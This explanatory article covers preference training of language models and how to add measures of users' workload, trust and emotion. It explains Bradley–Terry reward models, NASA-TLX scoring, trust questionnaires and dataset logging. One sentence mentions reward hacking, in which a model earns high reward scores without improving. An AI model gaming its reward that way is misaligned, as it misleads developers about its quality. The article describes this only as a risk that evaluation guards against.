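# Training and evaluating language models with measures of users' workload, feelings and trust

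## Why add human measures to preference labels

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies that make chat assistants tune these models largely on preference labels, which people create by comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking the one they like better. Some researchers want to add human measures, which are recorded signs of a person's mental state while using a model. Examples include questionnaire answers about effort or trust, the time someone takes to choose, eye movements while reading, and electrical activity in the brain. This research is new, and most of its experiments are small.

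A tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give. The chatbot shows two answers side by side, and both correctly say two months. One takes three lines and adds that a later clause is ambiguous. The other goes through every clause over two screens and presents the figure as beyond dispute. She reads both, rereading parts, and picks the long one because it looks thorough. The reading has taken fifteen minutes and left her tired and more certain of the two months than the lease justifies.

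The developer keeps only a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the one the annotator preferred. The pair doesn't record how strongly she preferred it, or her rereading, fatigue and false certainty. Some interfaces ask for more than a choice. For example, annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude graded pairs on an eight-point scale. But as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on preference training, almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

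Both of the tenant's problems are plausible. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) compared simple and complex chatbot dialogues using the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a six-item questionnaire on the workload of a task. People reported higher mental demand with the complex dialogues, while physical demand did not differ reliably. Higher mental demand also went with slightly more accurate recall (r = 0.13). *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive an answer sounds and how certain the model is internally, so readers can infer almost nothing about the model's certainty from its tone. Yet annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) preferred more assertive outputs, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors.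 The 2023 and 2024 studies used models that are now several generations old, and the size of the effects may have changed since.

### How preference training works

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

Preference training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on questions and answers until it follows instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human preference as a score. Finally, they use the score to tune the language model.

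The step from choices to scores rests on a statistical formula of 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an answer. The probability that a person prefers $y_c$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

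The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

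The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, and the correction is larger when it trails.

Developers can use the resulting score for tuning or selection. In tuning, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In selection, often called best-of-N, the language model stays unchanged. It writes N answers, and the system shows the one with the top score. Direct preference optimization instead trains the language model on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of commercial chat models in production, describes Bradley–Terry reward models that guide the reinforcement learning. Its developers add a second kind of preference model for evaluation,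 partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without getting better.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what information a score learned from preference pairs can contain. For each prompt, the pairs encode only the probability that one answer beats another, for each two answers that people compared. Adding the same number to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. The Bradley–Terry formula fits the probabilities exactly if, for instance, the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate pools. When it does not fit, training settles on the closest probabilities the formula can express, giving the most weight to the pairs that people compared most often.

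If the tenant's fatigue does not change which answer people pick, it leaves no trace in the data, and collecting more pairs will not help. If it does change their picks, the labels reflect it but don't identify it as a cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists fatigue among the things that real labels reflect, along with ambiguity, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Nobody can separate these influences using the label alone.

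*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out some cruder limits too. The basic formula has no place for a tie, and it reduces every kind of quality to one number. Longer answers, like the tenant's two screens of text, also tend to score higher.

### What people can measure, and what for

Reported measures are what people say when asked, such as their answers on a NASA-TLX form, a rating of trust or a written note of what they were thinking. Behavioural measures are based on what people do, such as how long they take to choose, where they look, how they edit an answer or whether they rephrase a question. Physiological measures are taken from the body and include pulse, skin conductance and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Behavioural and physiological measures are mostly implicit signals, which people give off without being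 asked. In all three classes, a score is only a proxy for a construct, the mental state one wants to know about. For example, a long response time may mean that the person was in doubt or that they were interrupted.

How a developer uses a measure matters as much as its class. Suppose the tenant had rated her workload at 70 out of 100.

- As a **training target**, the rating becomes part of the reward, and the model learns to write answers that people find less demanding.
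- As an **extra input to a reward model**, it is one more clue for predicting her choice. The goal stays the same.
- As a **weight on labels**, it governs how much her choice counts; a developer might discount the pick of an exhausted reader.
- As **live feedback**, it changes the conversation while it runs, perhaps by shortening the next answer.
- As an **evaluation score**, it stays out of training and serves to compare one model with another.

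Each use has examples, though some are only approximate. The clearest precedents for the training target are outside language. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses the brain's involuntary response to a perceived error as a reward for a robot. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) feeds eye-movement features into a reward model along with the text. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) comes close to weighting labels, using the speed of a choice to estimate the strength of the preference. *Aura* (2026) uses live feedback to adapt a response to the user's emotion within a single turn. For evaluation, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares 28 models on five dimensions, one of which covers trust, ethics and safety.

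### The case for, and two different aims

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should consider people's concerns and goals at every stage, from gathering data to deployment, and not only in a short stretch of tuning near the end. They list users' edits, gaze, EEG and pulse among the kinds of data that could help. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, tells executives that they can learn little from technical performance metrics about whether these systems benefit their users.

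Some evidence supports the premise that the text of a conversation leaves much out. *ThoughtTrace* pairs real conversations with what users reported thinking during them. The thoughts differed in meaning from the messages, frontier models had trouble inferring them from the context, and knowing them improved predictions of what the user did next. These results are a good argument for asking users directly, but they give no particular support to using sensors.

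The gaze and response-time papers make the narrower complaint that preference labels are an inefficient way to learn preferences. As Sawarni and colleagues point out, a choice shows which answer the user preferred but not how strongly. When one option nearly always wins, further choices add very little information. Asking for a rating as well takes effort from the user, whereas timing the choice adds almost no burden, and quick choices tend to go with strong preferences. Their experiments used synthetic data and images, so applying the method to text is still an extrapolation. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues stress instead that annotators are expensive and often disagree, whereas eye movements show attention word by word. They also claim that eye-tracking, unlike questionnaires, does not suffer from human biases. That is too strong, because somebody still has to interpret a reader's glances,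 even if the reader can hardly fake them out of politeness.

Using human measures to predict preference labels is a separate project from using them to change the goal of training, and it is easy to cite the results of one in support of the other. These papers use gaze and response time to predict the label better, so the reward model succeeds when it picks the answer the person picked. In the tenant's case that would be the long, overconfident one, and a more accurate reward model would learn her choice faster and more firmly. Her fatigue matters only to someone who wants to change the goal of training, which is closer to what Ziems and colleagues want, though they do not propose workload questionnaires as a training signal when they discuss data and preference training.

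### The case against

The most obvious objection is cost. Ordinary preference labels are already expensive: Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away. He also observes that richer feedback, such as written critiques or marks on single words, is harder to collect and little used. Sensors add equipment and privacy problems, and an eye-tracker is usually not available when the finished model is in use. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge these problems and work with synthetic signals, which a model predicts from the text. This solves the supply problem, but a predictor that has only the text cannot detect that a particular reader is worn out. Synthetic signals also have to be checked against data from real people. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) compared workload ratings from 162 participants, 54 for each of three tasks, with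 the estimates of a language-model agent.

Noisy brain signals can still be useful for training, at least in principle, though many EEG systems are hard to scale because they need calibration for each user. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used recordings from twelve people and found that the signals sped up learning for nearly all of them, including those whose signals the decoder read only moderately well. The comparison was with a learner that received only sparse rewards, so it doesn't show whether noisy signals would add anything to a clear preference label. Self-reported measures can also provide little to train on. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, with a sample of 23,404, comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie 65% of the time, against 10% for the overall winner. Perhaps the models were alike in this respect,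 or perhaps an ordinary chat gives people nothing to judge it by. Either way, a developer training on such ratings would get few usable pairs.

The strongest objection is that even a perfect measure of how someone feels may bring a developer no closer to what matters. Ziems and colleagues themselves give the example of a person learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. The behavioural signals suggest that the model should comply, but a model meant to help the person learn would offer hints. Developers can also often check directly whether an answer is correct. The RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the result, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Where such a check exists, there seems to be little reason to start with skin conductance. The lease is a harder case, because part of the problem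 there was in the reader's mind.

### Perceived and actual quality

Perceived quality is how good, easy or helpful a person judges an answer or session to be. Actual quality is how good the answer or its result is according to a check that does not depend on the user's impression. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* makes much the same distinction when it warns that a pleasing response is not necessarily useful.

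Users' ratings often agree with direct checks of the work. For example, a photographer asks a language model for a script to rename 400 files by date, runs it, and rates it highly. A second program compares the names with the dates and finds all 400 correct.

Suppose the learner gets the direct answers he asks for. He finishes his exercises in ten minutes and calls the session excellent. On a test the next morning, without the chatbot, he solves two problems out of ten. A classmate who got hints finds her session tiresome but solves seven. Ratings of ease and helpfulness would rank his session above hers, even though she did better on the test.

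A developer would have to check both whether the tenant's answer is right and whether her confidence is justified. Two months is the right answer, but she is more confident than she should be. A trust rating at the end of her session would have been high, and to learn that it was too high, the developer would have to compare it with how often the model's unhedged statements about leases are true.

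## Choosing and scoring a questionnaire

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots leaves people like the tenant less worn out and less misled. The cheapest method is to ask them, but the developer first has to decide which construct to measure, which questionnaire suits it, when to ask, and how to score the answers.

Researchers do not even agree on what workload is. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) review workload research in human–computer interaction and cite a count of 68 definitions. Some define workload by the task, some by the person's effort, and most by a combination of task, effort and performance. In a sample of 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference in the field, they found 22 terms for what the NASA-TLX measures, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". These two terms mean different things, since an expert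 may find a difficult task no strain.

The choice matters for the tenant because the NASA-TLX has no question about fatigue. An earlier nine-item version had one, but according to NASA's manual, the designers found fatigue irrelevant to workload and dropped it. The form would measure her effort in reading two screens of text, but researchers would need to add a question about her tiredness and use a different instrument to measure her misplaced certainty.

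### The NASA-TLX and its two scores

Hart (1986) published the questionnaire as a paper booklet, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, after three years of work and more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. Each of its six items is rated on a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, the person then compares all 15 pairs of items and picks the item in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. An item's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5.

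Here is how one session might come out:

| Item | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, controlling and other bodily activity | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | Success in reaching the goal, and satisfaction with it | 30 | 3 | 90 |
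| Effort | How hard they worked to perform as they did | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement, as against contentment | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 255 | 15 | 790 |

The weighted score divides the last column by the sum of the weights. The unweighted score, known as Raw TLX, is the plain average of the ratings:

$$\text{weighted} = \frac{790}{15} \approx 52.7, \qquad \text{unweighted} = \frac{255}{6} = 42.5.$$

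The two scores differ by ten points only because they are calculated differently. Physical demand, rated 5, drops out of the weighted score, while mental demand counts for a third of it. Reading a chatbot's answers takes almost no physical work, so the unweighted score will often be lower in this field. Comparing a weighted score from one paper with an unweighted score from another is therefore a mistake, and an easy one to make. Of the papers that Babaei and colleagues sampled, 14 explicitly reported the unweighted score, two reported the weighted one, and most of the rest gave too little detail to tell.

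The weights in the table are also inconsistent. Babaei and colleagues point out that someone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three weights of 3 mean that this person's choices were circular, for example picking time pressure over performance, performance over effort, and then effort over time pressure. The effect on the score is small here, because any consistent ranking of those three items would put it between 50.7 and 54.7. A more serious complaint is that the method fixes the range of the weights in advance, so the top item can never count for more than a third of the score's total weight, however much it dominated the task. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) also criticize the pairwise method in *Weight watchers*.

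Unweighted scoring looks like the sensible default, since it spares every participant 15 pairwise choices. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in some and equally sensitive in others, "so it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis that found averaging, not the weights, reduced disagreement between raters. A NASA app makes the pairwise step optional.

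Participants can misread the performance item because its line runs from "good" on the left to "poor" on the right, while the other five run from low to high. The 30 in the table therefore means that the person felt fairly successful. The instructions in NASA's manual warn participants that this order has confused people. If the person took the right-hand end for success and marked 70 to express the same satisfaction, the unweighted score would rise from 42.5 to 49.2 and the weighted score from 52.7 to 60.7. An analyst can introduce the same error later by reversing an item that already ran in the right direction.

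In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people rated the work of designing fairness criteria on lines from 0 to 21. According to the paper, the researchers reversed the item on how well participants thought they had done, so that lower always means better. Two participants scored 17 on it. They may have thought they had done badly, or they may have misread the line, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

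### Trust and emotion

A standard choice for measuring trust in a machine is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about an automated system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for instance that it is dependable. Researchers commonly reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting them from 8, then average all twelve into one score. It is useful to check the individual answers too, because someone who rates every statement 6 has contradicted themselves, yet their average of 4.3 looks like moderate trust.

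A trust score measures what people believe, and people don't always act on their beliefs. A tenant might trust a chatbot and still call a housing adviser because a mistake would cost her a month's rent, or distrust it and follow its answer anyway because the letting office closes in ten minutes. To measure reliance, a developer has to record what people do with the chatbot's answers, including some wrong ones. Someone who follows nine out of ten correct answers and nine out of ten wrong ones relies on the system indiscriminately. Someone who follows nine of the correct answers but only two of the wrong ones is far better protected from its mistakes, yet both people could give the same trust rating.

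Two well-known questionnaires measure emotion. The Self-Assessment Manikin (Bradley and Lang, 1994) has three rows of cartoon figures on which people mark how pleasant, how aroused and how in control they feel. It takes a few seconds and needs almost no reading. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS; Watson, Clark and Tellegen, 1988) lists twenty words, such as "interested", "proud", "upset" and "nervous", which people rate from 1 to 5. The ten positive and ten negative words are totalled separately, so a session can score as both exciting and irritating. PANAS has no word for calm or tired, and a low arousal mark on the Manikin could mean either. A developer who cares about the tenant's fatigue would do best to ask her in plain words how tired she is.

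All three questionnaires are older than today's chatbots. They can still be used, but a chatbot can sound warm, apologise and flatter, so users' answers to a statement written for industrial automation may reflect the chatbot's manner as well as their trust in it.

### When to ask, and whose answers to compare

NASA's manual allows ratings during a task, after each part of it, or at the end. Frequent ratings interrupt people. Completing the full form after every turn of a ten-turn conversation takes 60 ratings, which becomes a second task with its own workload. If the developer waits until the end, the answer depends on memory and condenses the whole session into one mark. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that distinguishes peak, average and accumulated workload. A rating reflects all three, but nobody knows exactly in what proportions.

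A user's workload might stay at 40 throughout one ten-minute conversation. In another, it might be 20 for nine minutes and then jump to 100 for the last minute, when the chatbot gives one baffling answer. The second conversation has a lower average workload (28) but a much higher peak, so an end-of-session rating could rank either one higher. The difference matters because fixing one bad answer is quite different from fixing a tedious conversation.

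A reasonable compromise is to ask one short question at a few natural breaks and give the full form at the end. Researchers have also built scales for repeated use, such as the Instantaneous Self-Assessment. Another option, suggested by the manual, is to replay a video of the session and stop it after each segment for a rating. In two simulator studies, one of them on helicopter flight, such ratings correlated highly with those people gave at the time. Rereading a chat transcript might help people remember in a similar way, but this is a guess based on simulator studies that used video.

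Earlier tasks also affect ratings. Hart warns that an easy task can feel even easier after a gruelling one, and that people adjust how they use the scale to suit the range of tasks in the experiment. She recommends giving everyone the same experiences or instructions as anchors for the scale. Varying the order of the conditions also helps. The medium has an effect too. Babaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported a higher workload for the same task when they filled in the form on a computer than when they did so on paper.

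People also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 18 participants did broadly the same activity, and their average ratings ranged from 2.33 to 11.33 on the 21-point scales. Some surely found it harder than others did, but some may simply avoid the upper half of any scale. If the lowest rater had tried one chatbot and the highest rater another, we could learn almost nothing about the chatbots from the nine-point gap. When each person tries both, any constant habit cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. Where that isn't practical, researchers can assign people to chatbots at random and use a larger sample.

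For the same reason, a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Prompt-with-Me*, Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi (2025) had 11 software developers try a tool for storing and improving prompts, and they describe the developers' mean NASA-TLX score of 21 as low cognitive load. It is low compared with the average of 42 that Babaei and colleagues cite from a review of 556 papers. But they also cite two groups who only waited and still scored 12.0 and 14.8, and typical values vary with the field, the technology and the setting. Hart thinks researchers are a long way from a "redline", a score above which workload is too high for any task. Scores also can't safely be compared as ratios. One study found an S-shaped relation between workload and ratings, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

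### Reliability and validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. One test is to repeat it after equally hard work, which should produce similar scores. Another is internal consistency, the degree to which scores on the items rise and fall together. Researchers usually express this as Cronbach's alpha and often want it above 0.7. Internal consistency suits the trust scale better than the NASA-TLX, because the trust scale's twelve items all concern trust in one system and should produce related scores. The NASA-TLX includes mental and physical demand, which need not rise together and won't in a chat, where users do little physical work.

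Validity means that the score reflects the construct and not something else, and it is harder to establish than reliability. A trust questionnaire on which a friendly chatbot scores 6 every time would be perfectly reliable but might be measuring friendliness. Researchers check whether the score agrees with other measures of the same state (convergence) and whether it changes when they deliberately change that state (sensitivity). If a person marks the most unpleasant figure on the Manikin but scores low on the negative words of PANAS, at least one of the two measures is missing part of how the person feels.

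The original documentation of the NASA-TLX does poorly by modern standards. It scores 38% in the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, because it passes five of thirteen checks (*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025). The 1986 package includes a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no analysis of how the items group together. The score covers only this original package, and many researchers have evaluated the scale since.

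Some recent evidence is discouraging. Babaei and colleagues had 100 people learn an unfamiliar way of entering text, in an easy or a hard version, and fill in both the NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which asks about 17 separate demands such as short-term memory and recognising words. They report that the questionnaires lacked both convergence (agreement with each other) and sensitivity (to the difference in difficulty). In the chatbot task of *Synthetic TLX*, however, people reported significantly more workload in both versions designed to be more demanding. The study designs may explain part of the conflict. Each person in the chatbot task tried every version, whereas each person in the text-entry task tried only one, so differences in how people use the scale affected the comparison between easy and hard.

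Evidence of a questionnaire's validity is also specific to the form that was tested. In the CHI sample, 14 papers described altered scales, for example with seven or ten points in place of the original intervals. Hart doesn't object to adapting the items to a new task, as long as researchers test the new version before using it and stop calling it the NASA-TLX.

### What critics say about the NASA-TLX, and the replies

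Critics mainly object that the total averages ratings of different things. Two participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* both averaged 9.67, but one reported strong time pressure (13) and a good result (4), while the other reported little time pressure (5) and a poor result (17). *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) relays the same warning that a single total can obscure where the load came from. Babaei and colleagues add that the designers chose items because they correlated with workload, and limited them to six to keep the form short. There is therefore no theoretical basis for grouping these six items or for assuming that they cover all of workload.

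Hart has two answers. The first is that users of the scale can analyse the items separately, and she counts the items' diagnostic value among the scale's lasting strengths. The second is for users who complain that the items correlate. She takes this as a sign that all of them measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. Each answer is fair, but the more the items measure one thing, the less a developer can learn from looking at them separately. The first answer is more useful in practice, and publishing all six item means beside the total takes no extra work.

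The other long-running complaint is that reported load often doesn't match performance. People who face a harder task may try harder, so their results stay the same while the strain goes up. Performance can also affect reported load, since people who have just failed tend to report a higher workload. And performance can change while load stays the same. Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links*, gave some readers of a scientific paper a tool that linked its figures to the relevant passages. Those readers did better on a quiz, with no evidence of a higher cognitive load.

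Hart accepts the point but argues that designers need to ask about workload because they can't infer it from performance. People can perform well under unacceptable strain, and a monitoring job that looks undemanding can be exhausting because it is so dull. This is a good reason to ask, but it also means that no pattern of performance could show the questionnaire to be wrong, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments that deliberately change the workload. The scale's "Performance" item is also awkward because it records the user's own impression of success. A chatbot that makes people feel they did well will lower the workload score whether they did well or not.

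### Load the task needs and load the answer adds

Cognitive load theory, which comes from educational psychology, separates two things that a total workload score combines. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the subject, and extraneous load comes from the way it is presented. (A third kind, germane load, originally meant the effort of learning. Sweller, who founded the theory, later redefined it as the capacity a person spends on intrinsic load.) Babaei and colleagues caution against treating cognitive load and workload as the same construct, but chatbot developers need the distinction between intrinsic and extraneous load because a model can reduce only the latter. For example, a chatbot can't make a lease less complicated, but it can avoid taking two screens to explain that the lease requires two months' notice.

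The chatbot task in *Synthetic TLX* shows how a total workload score can mix intrinsic load with load from bad presentation. Participants solved a mystery by asking a chatbot for files with clues, and the researchers added up the six ratings, for a maximum of 600. The ordinary chatbot scored 276.5 on average. A version with added complexity scored 344.9, and a needlessly repetitive one, which restated each request and summarised each file again, scored 314.4. Nobody could tell from the last two scores alone which chatbot's presentation needed fixing. The labels are also open to dispute, because the version meant to raise intrinsic load also inserted advertisements into the conversation, which most users would call bad presentation.

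*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* reports a study with 1,648 participants. Its complex dialogue described performing artists by comparing them with one another, saying that the fourth played as many shows as the second and earned the same as the third. A small table would have removed most of the work of keeping track of these comparisons. The mental load of the complex dialogue also strengthened some of the biases under study, such as the preference for whichever option counted as the status quo.

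A developer can separate the two loads by keeping the task the same and varying only the answer. If many tenants ask the same question about the same lease and are randomly given either the three-line reply or the two-screen one, the average difference in their scores is due to the writing. Babaei and colleagues point to a more direct method, using questionnaires designed for cognitive load, including one by Klepsch and co-authors (2017) that addresses each kind separately. But people filling in such a form have to sort their effort by its cause, and the tenant may not be able to do that. Having seen only the long answer, she could easily attribute her fifteen minutes to the lease.

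## Recording conversations and human measures together

A questionnaire score is of little use to a developer who doesn't know which conversation produced it. If the tenant's mental-demand rating of 70 is in one file and her chat is in another, with no shared code or timestamp to link them, the developer can't tell what she found hard. For each person, a usable dataset records what she and the model wrote, what state she was in, and whether she ended up with a correct answer. Several research groups have recorded the first two together, but fewer have checked the answer. No published dataset appears to combine conversation logs, workload, trust and sensor recordings.

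### From recruitment to release

Recruitment limits what the data can show. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They wanted participants who disagree about values, so they used samples matched to the British and American censuses and quotas for 33 other countries. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) picked 50 people from more than 600 applicants for *EmoHarbor*, a project on emotional support. Each needed experience with language models, a personal problem to discuss and a stable psychological condition. Requiring psychological stability protects participants, but it also excludes the people whom a bad answer could hurt most.

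Participants give their consent before any recording starts. A good consent form asks about each measure separately, because someone who is happy to rate an answer may not want their eye movements recorded. Some studies also depend on withholding information from participants. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people health texts labelled as written by a professional or by an AI, and recorded their gaze, heartbeat and skin conductance. The participants didn't know that some labels were false, since a warning would have made them suspicious of every label. Researchers who use such a design should tell participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

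A baseline survey comes before the conversation, because the conversation may change the answers. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, and gave them an eight-item questionnaire on trust in language models before each session. When they tested the questionnaire, they dropped one item that fitted poorly with the others. They also left out 69 people who had never heard of language models and so were unlikely to have an opinion on trusting them.

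Sensors also need a baseline, since a pulse of 85 is 25 beats above rest for a person whose resting pulse is 60 but only 5 above for a person whose resting pulse is 80. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues had students sit still for 30 seconds before they began to program (*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, 2026).

A baseline can't replace measures taken during use. Kirk and colleagues asked people in advance how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity. After each conversation, people rated the same qualities in the model they had preferred and said how much each had mattered to their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with their earlier answers.

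Researchers then have to decide how freely people may talk. Kirk and colleagues had up to four models answer the participant's opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, so that length would not sway the scores and people would not tire. This limit makes sense for studying preferences, but it means the data contain nothing like the tenant's two screens of text.

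Carrillo and colleagues controlled the conversations more tightly. They fixed the topic, set the length at ten turns and required at least 50 words in the first message. They also gave the model hidden instructions, including one never to let the user change the subject. That instruction may have caused any irritation users felt by the end.

Ratings can apply to a single turn or to a whole session. Kirk and colleagues collected scores at every turn and more detailed ratings at the end. In *ThoughtTrace*, people could attach private notes to any message, explaining why they sent it or how they reacted to an answer. These notes give detail that a final rating lacks, but writing them can change the conversation. *ThoughtTrace* warns that people who know they must explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions or more extreme preferences, because these are easier to put into words. A comparison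 group that chatted without writing notes would show how large this effect is.

Most projects leave out the outcome check, but Burelli and colleagues scored each student's program against a rubric. For the lease, a housing lawyer could write down the correct notice period and how certain it is before seeing any chatbot's answer. The developer would then ask the tenant what she plans to do and how sure she is.

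Finally, the researchers clean the data and release them. If they also publish the raw recordings, other people can question the cleaning. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which covers 24 readers, offers its eye-tracking data in raw, filtered and fully processed form. Version numbers are just as important, because anyone trying to reproduce a result would need to know which version of the data it came from. The full paper on *ThoughtTrace* reports 2,155 conversations and 10,174 thoughts, while the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports 2,206 and 10,556.

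### A sample record

Here is how one turn of the tenant's conversation might look in such a dataset:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person, session, turn | P-0417, session 2, turn 3 |
| User's text | "How much notice do I have to give?" |
| Model's text | The full two-screen answer, with numbered sentences |
| Model version | Exact release, hidden instructions, settings |
| Timestamps | Question sent 14:02:31.4; answer on screen 14:02:40.0; next click 14:17:40.0 |
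| Rating for this turn | Mental demand 70 out of 100, given at 14:17:52 |
| Ratings for the session | All six NASA-TLX items; all twelve trust items |
| Sensor window | Gaze and skin conductance, 14:02:35.0 to 14:17:45.0; 91% of gaze samples usable |
| Task result | Notice period correct; her confidence 99%; lawyer's confidence 80% |
| Consent | Research: yes. Training commercial models: no. Public release of sensor data: no |

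The record should give the exact model version because companies update models without changing the name that users see. It should also include any hidden instructions. Without them, someone who later analyzes the Carrillo and colleagues data might mistake the effect of those instructions for a tendency of some models to avoid changing the subject.

The timestamps should come from the user's screen, because a server records when it finished an answer, and the text may reach the reader seconds later or appear word by word. Even an accurate timestamp on a written comment shows when the participant typed it, not when they had the thought. Participants in ThoughtTrace, for example, could add notes at any point, including after the ten-minute timer had run out.

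A rating also needs a window, the stretch of time it describes. In *PPTP* (2025), a study of people working with a robot, participants rated their trust each time they finished placing a block. To train a predictor on continuous sensor data, the researchers assumed that trust stayed constant between ratings. But if the robot makes a mistake between two ratings, the seconds before the mistake get the same label as the seconds after it.

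### Keeping the clocks together

The chat program and the sensor usually have separate clocks, and a difference of a few seconds is enough to spoil the data. Suppose that the tenant reads the short answer this time, and an eye-tracker shows when she reads each sentence:

| Sentence | When she reads it |
|---|---|
| 1. You must give two months' notice. | 10.0 to 12.5 seconds |
| 2. A later clause is ambiguous and might change this. | 12.5 to 16.0 seconds |
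| 3. Send your notice by post and keep a copy. | 16.0 to 19.0 seconds |

Her skin conductance starts to rise at 17.0 seconds. Skin conductance typically responds a second or more after its cause. If we allow two seconds, the cause falls at 15.0 seconds, while she is reading about the ambiguous clause.

If the sensor's clock is three seconds fast, it logs the rise at 20.0 seconds, and the analyst subtracts two seconds and wrongly attributes the rise to the third sentence. If the clock is three seconds slow, the analyst attributes it to the first. A model trained on the first of these errors would learn to stop telling people to use the post. Recruiting more people wouldn't help if they all used the same equipment, because a constant offset moves every recorded reaction in the same direction.

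Brain signals need even more precise timing. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, calibrated a classifier that detects whether a person agrees with what they have just seen. It uses the EEG from 200 to 650 milliseconds after an event, so with an offset of half a second it would receive none of the EEG it needs.

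Burelli and colleagues used the Lab Streaming Layer, software that records several devices against a common clock. Mihić Zidar and colleagues used it too, then transcribed the speech with a timestamp for every word and used these times to estimate and correct any remaining offset between the EEG and the audio.

A text chat has no audio to check against, but researchers can create an event that every device records, such as a key press that also sends a pulse to the sensor. One such marker reveals the offset. Two markers, at the start and the end, also reveal whether one clock runs faster than the other. If the markers fall at $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the chat log and at $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the sensor file, a reaction at sensor time $s$ belongs at this time in the chat:

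$$t = c_1 + (s - s_1)\,\frac{c_2 - c_1}{s_2 - s_1}.$$

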